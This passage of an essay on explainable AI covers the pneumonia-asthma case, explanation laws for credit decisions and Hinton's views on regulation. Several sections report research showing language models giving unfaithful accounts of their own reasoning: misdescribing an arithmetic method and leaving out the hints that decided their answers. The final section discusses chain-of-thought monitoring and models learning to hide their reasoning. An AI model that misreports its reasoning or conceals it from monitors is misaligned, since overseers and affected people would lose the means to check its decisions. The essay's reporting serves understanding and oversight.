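An older medical case shows what a good test score can miss. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, looked back in 2015 at a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.77. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guesswork.)

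Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma raises the risk. But the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent asthma patients home.

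Testing the model on more of the same records would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test records had received intensive care too, so rating them as low risk would have improved the model's score.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They abandoned the networks anyway because they could not tell what else might be wrong. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and looked safe as a result. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but in a form they could fix by changing one weight.

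Caruana and colleagues then showed that a readable model no longer had to be less accurate. They used records from the same project to train a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 facts, plus ten terms for pairs of facts. It scored 0.857, slightly ahead of logistic regression at 0.843 and two less readable methods at 0.846 and 0.849. It had learned that asthma was protective, and anyone could see this on the graph and delete it. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, which the researchers thought might have the same cause.

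Hinton could reply that regulators should insist on a trial in which doctors act on the predictions. Such a trial would probably reveal the mistake, but some asthma patients might die during it, and a trial with few pregnant women could miss a similar error about them. The readable model let doctors find the fault before anyone was at risk. However, they found it because they knew that asthma is dangerous, and they might have missed an equally false pattern in an obscure blood test.

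### Whether explanations help doctors

Most medical AI reads images, and doctors using it usually get a post hoc explanation instead of a readable model, with mixed results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which some radiologists saw only an AI's predictions and others also saw explanations. Those with explanations were more accurate overall, and followed the AI 82.1% of the time when it was right, compared with 72.4% for those without. But when the AI was wrong, they overruled it only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for those without. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%. The explanations seem mostly to have made radiologists trust the AI more, which helps as long as the AI is usually right.

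Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure, along with AI predictions, some of them deliberately biased. The biased predictions cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with explanations that should have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

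Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold". An earlier article by Babic and others, quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), makes the same complaint as Rudin, that post hoc explanations are not necessarily the real reasons for a prediction. *The AI/ML Wars* discusses randomised trials as the alternative for high-risk uses, which is close to what Hinton wanted. Rudin's criticism can therefore support either side, because it is a reason to use an interpretable model where one exists and to rely on tests otherwise.

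Still, an unreliable explanation can be a useful clue. In *Explainable artificial intelligence*, Miller argues that accuracy is not enough, though without mentioning Hinton. Miller imagines a company checking software that ranks CVs. An explanation program reports that the software marked a woman down for having led a women-in-technology society. The company then looks for a counterfactual explanation and finds that she would have been shortlisted if her CV had looked more like a man's. A real system at Amazon had this fault. It had learned from ten years of Amazon's hiring decisions and hardly ever shortlisted women.

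### Rules a person can read

Symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules, can explain its decisions more directly. Suppose a lending program contains the rule that anyone with three missed payments in a year needs a guarantor. If it refuses someone under that rule, it can print the rule and the three missed payments, which are the actual reasons for the refusal.

Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus wanted AI systems whose reasoning people could read. Lenat had spent almost forty years on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as millions of logical rules. Their paper *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, beginning with explaining the reasoning behind its answers. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, had already argued in *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with the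 computer scientist Ernest Davis, that AI should start from explicit knowledge of time, space and causes and learn the rest. Their main concern was that neural networks don't understand things, and readable reasoning was one benefit of the approach they proposed.

Hinton's example of a handwritten 2 is a good objection to relying on rules alone, because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably recognise one. Even readable rules can be hard to understand when there are many of them. Miller says early expert systems, which typically worked by rules, were very good at diagnosis, but doctors rejected them because they could not understand the systems' decisions.

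Hybrid systems combine neural networks with symbolic programs, and have produced readable reasons in at least one field, mathematics. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A neural network suggests extra points and lines to add to the diagram, and a symbolic program derives consequences from them until it reaches the answer. Nobody can say why the network suggested a particular point, but this hardly matters, because a person can check every line of the resulting proof. A hybrid system for hiring would offer no such check. If a neural network rates an applicant as "unreliable" and a readable rule then rejects unreliable applicants, she still can't see the reasons for the rating she wants to dispute.

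Marcus has also replied to Hinton directly, though about errors rather than a duty to explain. In a talk in Toronto, Hinton had said that when language models make things up they are doing what people do all the time, and gave Marcus's views on neural networks as an example. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus replied that people rarely invent things wholesale, whereas ChatGPT had claimed that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He added that similar errors can have quite different causes. The choice blindness experiment suggests that Marcus underestimates people's tendency to invent things. His point about causes is stronger, because if a machine's mistakes arise differently from a person's, people's experience with one another is a poor guide to when the machine will go wrong.

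### What language models say about themselves

Unlike a credit-scoring network, a language model will give reasons for its answer when asked, but those reasons can be misleading. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated the total while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

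The model had presumably learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and learned to do addition separately. Its explanation was much like the made-up story Hinton attributed to employers. But the researchers also found out what the model had really done through mechanistic interpretability, which examines a trained network's internal activity to work out what it computes. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, traced how its features affected one another, and tested their conclusions by suppressing or boosting features in the original. The substitute is an approximation, so Rudin's warning applies to it, and the findings are credible because of the tests on the original. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a company could not have relied on it to meet a legal demand for a full account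 of how such a model works.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not replace interpretability work, because the written reasoning can omit what determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and examining the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A bank that used such a model could give a refused applicant several paragraphs of reasoning that left out the deciding factor.

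## Explanation laws and Hinton's views on regulation since 2019

In 1976, ten years before Hinton's backpropagation paper, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require American lenders that turn down applicants to give them specific reasons in writing or tell them how to get those reasons. The reasons must include the deciding factor. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which sets out the details, does not allow a lender to say only that an applicant failed to reach the required score.

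### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For scores built from points, the official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to choose the reasons for a refusal. The lender averages the points that applicants who only just passed received for each factor, then reports the factors on which the refused applicant falls furthest below those averages. If the averages are 30 points for time in a job and 25 for existing debts, and the refused applicant has 10 and 22, the gaps are 20 and 3, so time in a job comes first. This works because the score is the sum of the points for each factor. In a neural network, time in a job has no fixed value, so the lender needs another method.

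The notice can be very short. The lender must name the factors it actually used, but "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. Congress wanted the notices to help people correct mistakes and improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders expect to explain their decisions. The rules don't require lenders to explain how the scoring system works, which is the kind of requirement Hinton opposed.

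The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers Regulation B, applied the duty to black-box models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own model was no defence. The bureau also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". In a second circular, released in 2023, the bureau told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

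The 2022 circular came closer to what Hinton feared than anything in the GDPR. Under it, consumer lenders could not legally use a black-box model if they could not give accurate reasons for its decisions, however well it predicted defaults.

The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", and the trade group America's Credit Unions stressed that such documents never had the force of law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it survived. Lenders lost a clear statement of how the bureau would apply that duty to AI, although the National Consumer Law Center (2025) told lawyers how they could keep using the withdrawn documents in court. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting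 Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports a new, similar circular in May 2026, but its number and content match the 2022 circular so closely that the date may be a mistake.

Another change to Regulation B affects Hinton's alternative, which was for regulators to run experiments to see whether a system is biased. The regulation used to recognise an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by treating a group worse in practice, even unintentionally. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes a 2026 rule that removed this test because the bureau now thinks the Act does not support it. An experiment that finds unequal results therefore counts for less under this Act than it did in 2018, and a false or suspicious reason in a refusal letter becomes more important as evidence.

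From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). A bank can provide these data without being able to explain how its model combined them. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules extending the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection.

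### The European rulings on credit scores

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions made without human involvement, which seemed to leave a gap. A credit agency could calculate a score by machine and say that the bank made the decision, while the bank did not know how the score was calculated. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The agency therefore has to explain it.

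In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court said what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency claimed trade secrecy. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

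An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. She sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. He also wanted the agency to list other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check its account. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

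The Court found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. This largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles, who had found such a right in the words "meaningful information". The Court relied on the purpose of those words, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision under Article 22 unless they know the reasons for it.

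The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she can understand. A formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain even when the process is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. The agency also had to explain why its real assessment of CK differed so much from the one it had sent her.

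A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the applicant may see. An Austrian law normally ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. The authority or court therefore has a chance to compare the explanation with the system, but the Court did not give the applicant herself the means to do so.

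The ruling's wording comes close to what Hinton opposed, because it requires companies to explain how a mechanism works, but in practice it requires much less than he feared. The Court rejected the full technical account that he thought impossible to give and accepted a counterfactual, which a bank can get even from a neural network. The right's weakness is that it works slowly. CK waited more than five years after her first court victory for an authoritative answer about a €10 contract.

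### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU added a more explicit right in its AI Act of 2024. Under Article 86, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure such as power and water. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, not the company that built it, must provide the explanation.

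Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision with the AI's help, as agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes. An employer who lets software rank the applicants and then picks from the top of the list would have to explain the software's role. Hiring was one of Hinton's examples, and the employer would have to give the kind of reasons he expected employers to make up. But an employer can describe the software's role and the main elements of a decision without knowing what any weight in the network does.

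It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU adopted an amendment called the AI Omnibus, part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved.

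The EU did not postpone Article 86. The amending text, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On paper, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2030 to comply. Read literally, the Act would keep every hiring and credit system now in use outside Article 86 until at least December 2027. A court could read the two provisions differently, but a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before then.

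The postponed EU rules are closer to what Hinton opposed. They require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. They also require testing and an appropriate level of accuracy, which Hinton would presumably welcome.

The GDPR's Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of conditions under which companies may make one. A company could justify an automated decision as necessary to conclude a contract even if a human could have made it. This change is in a separate bill on data law, not in the AI Omnibus. The proposal would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not abolish the right to information in Article 15, on which CK relied.

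### Costs and benefits

Lending is the field with the longest experience of a duty to explain decisions, and no disaster is visible there. When the CFPB announced its 2022 circular, it said that law-abiding companies had "long used advanced computational methods" and still managed to give their reasons, as quoted in Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022). The bureau gave no figures for this, but one example is Upstart, an American online lender that uses machine learning and has to send the same notices as other lenders. In 2019 the bureau published Upstart's own results, in which the company's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16% lower on average.

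The duty to explain may still have kept lenders from building better models. Some may have stayed with the simple regressions that American regulators favoured. If Rudin is right that simple models predict repayment about as well as complex ones, the loss is small. Measuring it would require comparing similar lenders with and without the duty, and no study appears to have done this.

The predicted end of deep learning in Europe did not happen. Britain kept the GDPR's rules on automated decisions when it left the EU, and in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms said they already used AI. But 46% said they only partly understood the AI they were using, often because another company had supplied it. These figures suggest that the law had not deterred firms from using black boxes, and that many would struggle to give the explanation that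 the Court of Justice now requires.

Lawsuits have stopped or restricted a few systems that people could not examine. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas allowed teachers in Houston to sue over a program that rated them by their pupils' test results, because they could not check whether their ratings were correct. The school district settled and agreed to stop using such scores to dismiss teachers unless they could challenge them. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system that searched for possible welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not verify how it worked. Both cases rested on constitutional or human rights, not on a law about explaining AI. The main problem in both was secrecy, which disclosure could have fixed, so they are weak evidence about whether a duty to explain would deprive people of an accurate neural network.

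The benefits are just as poorly documented. Millions of Americans have received notices of refusal since the 1970s, but there is little research on whether people understand them, correct errors because of them or succeed when they next apply. An accurate notice may still not help if it lists "length of employment" without specifying how long would be enough. The counterfactual that the Court of Justice accepted would give the applicant more information, but the ruling is too recent for anyone to know whether companies are providing it.

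None of these duties applies to Hinton's strongest example, a car's software recognising a pedestrian. Lenders can write refusal letters without explaining how a vision system recognises people, so their experience can't show what would happen if regulators required a full explanation of such a system before allowing it on the road.

### The risk of empty rationalisations

A duty to explain could also do harm by producing reasons that sound good but mean nothing. In his talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes much the same view of people as Hinton, and adds that a deep neural network doesn't reach its decisions by a chain of rational steps either. If the law requires rational explanations, Lee expects engineers to build AI that is very good at inventing them. Such a system could draw on far more precedents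 than any person and defend almost any decision so well that nobody could refute it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had used the schoolbook method of addition when it had used another, though nobody had trained it to deceive anyone about arithmetic. A bank, by contrast, would have a motive to prefer a more flattering explanation of its decisions. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues showed in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that different methods can explain the same decision differently, which lets a company choose the explanation that suits it. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don’t need it* (2023) adds that these methods come with useful guarantees only in simple settings, where people hardly need them, and criticizes laws granting a right to explanation for overlooking this problem.

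The American and European duties partly answer Lee, because they require true reasons, not just persuasive ones, and an investigator can test a stated reason by rerunning the model. FinRegLab, an American research group, and Stanford researchers tested tools for explaining credit models. They found that some of the tools could reliably identify the factors behind a refusal, even for complex models, though the quality varied. But checking a reason requires access to the model, so an applicant who receives a fluent letter cannot check whether its reasons are true. CK noticed a problem only because the agency's information pointed to good credit when the phone company had just refused her.

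### Hinton on regulation since 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, including the possibility that systems more intelligent than people would take control. He still thought neural networks were opaque, and he told CBS that October that once a network becomes really complicated, its designers know no more about what is going on inside it than they know about a person's brain. This comparison, which had been his reason for not demanding explanations in 2018, was now one of his reasons for worrying about AI.

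Hinton also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), published in the journal Science, with Yoshua Bengio and others. The paper says that developers can so far only test large models by trial and error, and argues that they need to learn how the models work inside. It recommends that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and that developers of the most dangerous models have to prove to regulators that the risks are acceptable. This goes well beyond judging a system by its accident rate. Unlike with self-driving cars, nobody can wait for accident statistics, because the catastrophe must not happen even once.

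The regulation Hinton has supported since then still relies mainly on tests. In 2024 he backed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models assess whether those models could cause mass casualties or similarly severe damage, and adopt a safety plan. The bill did not require anyone to explain a model's individual decisions. The governor vetoed it. In October 2025 Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

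Hinton is listed as an expert endorser of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues that bears more directly on explanations. It proposes that developers monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, to catch signs of planned misbehaviour. Such reasoning can leave out what determined an answer, as Anthropic's experiment with hints showed. But Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks a model has to use the written steps to work out the answer, so the steps are more than a justification produced afterwards. They call the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile, because further training might teach models to hide their reasoning or to stop putting it into words.

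Hinton's endorsement of this paper is consistent with what he said in 2018. Korbak and colleagues recommend a safety measure for developers to use alongside other checks, not a legal right to an explanation for people who have been refused a loan. His endorsement does show that he now sees some value in reading a neural network's stated reasons, even though they are unreliable. He does not appear to have withdrawn the remark about "a complete disaster", or to have repeated it since February 2020, when he made a similar point in his tweet about the AI surgeon.
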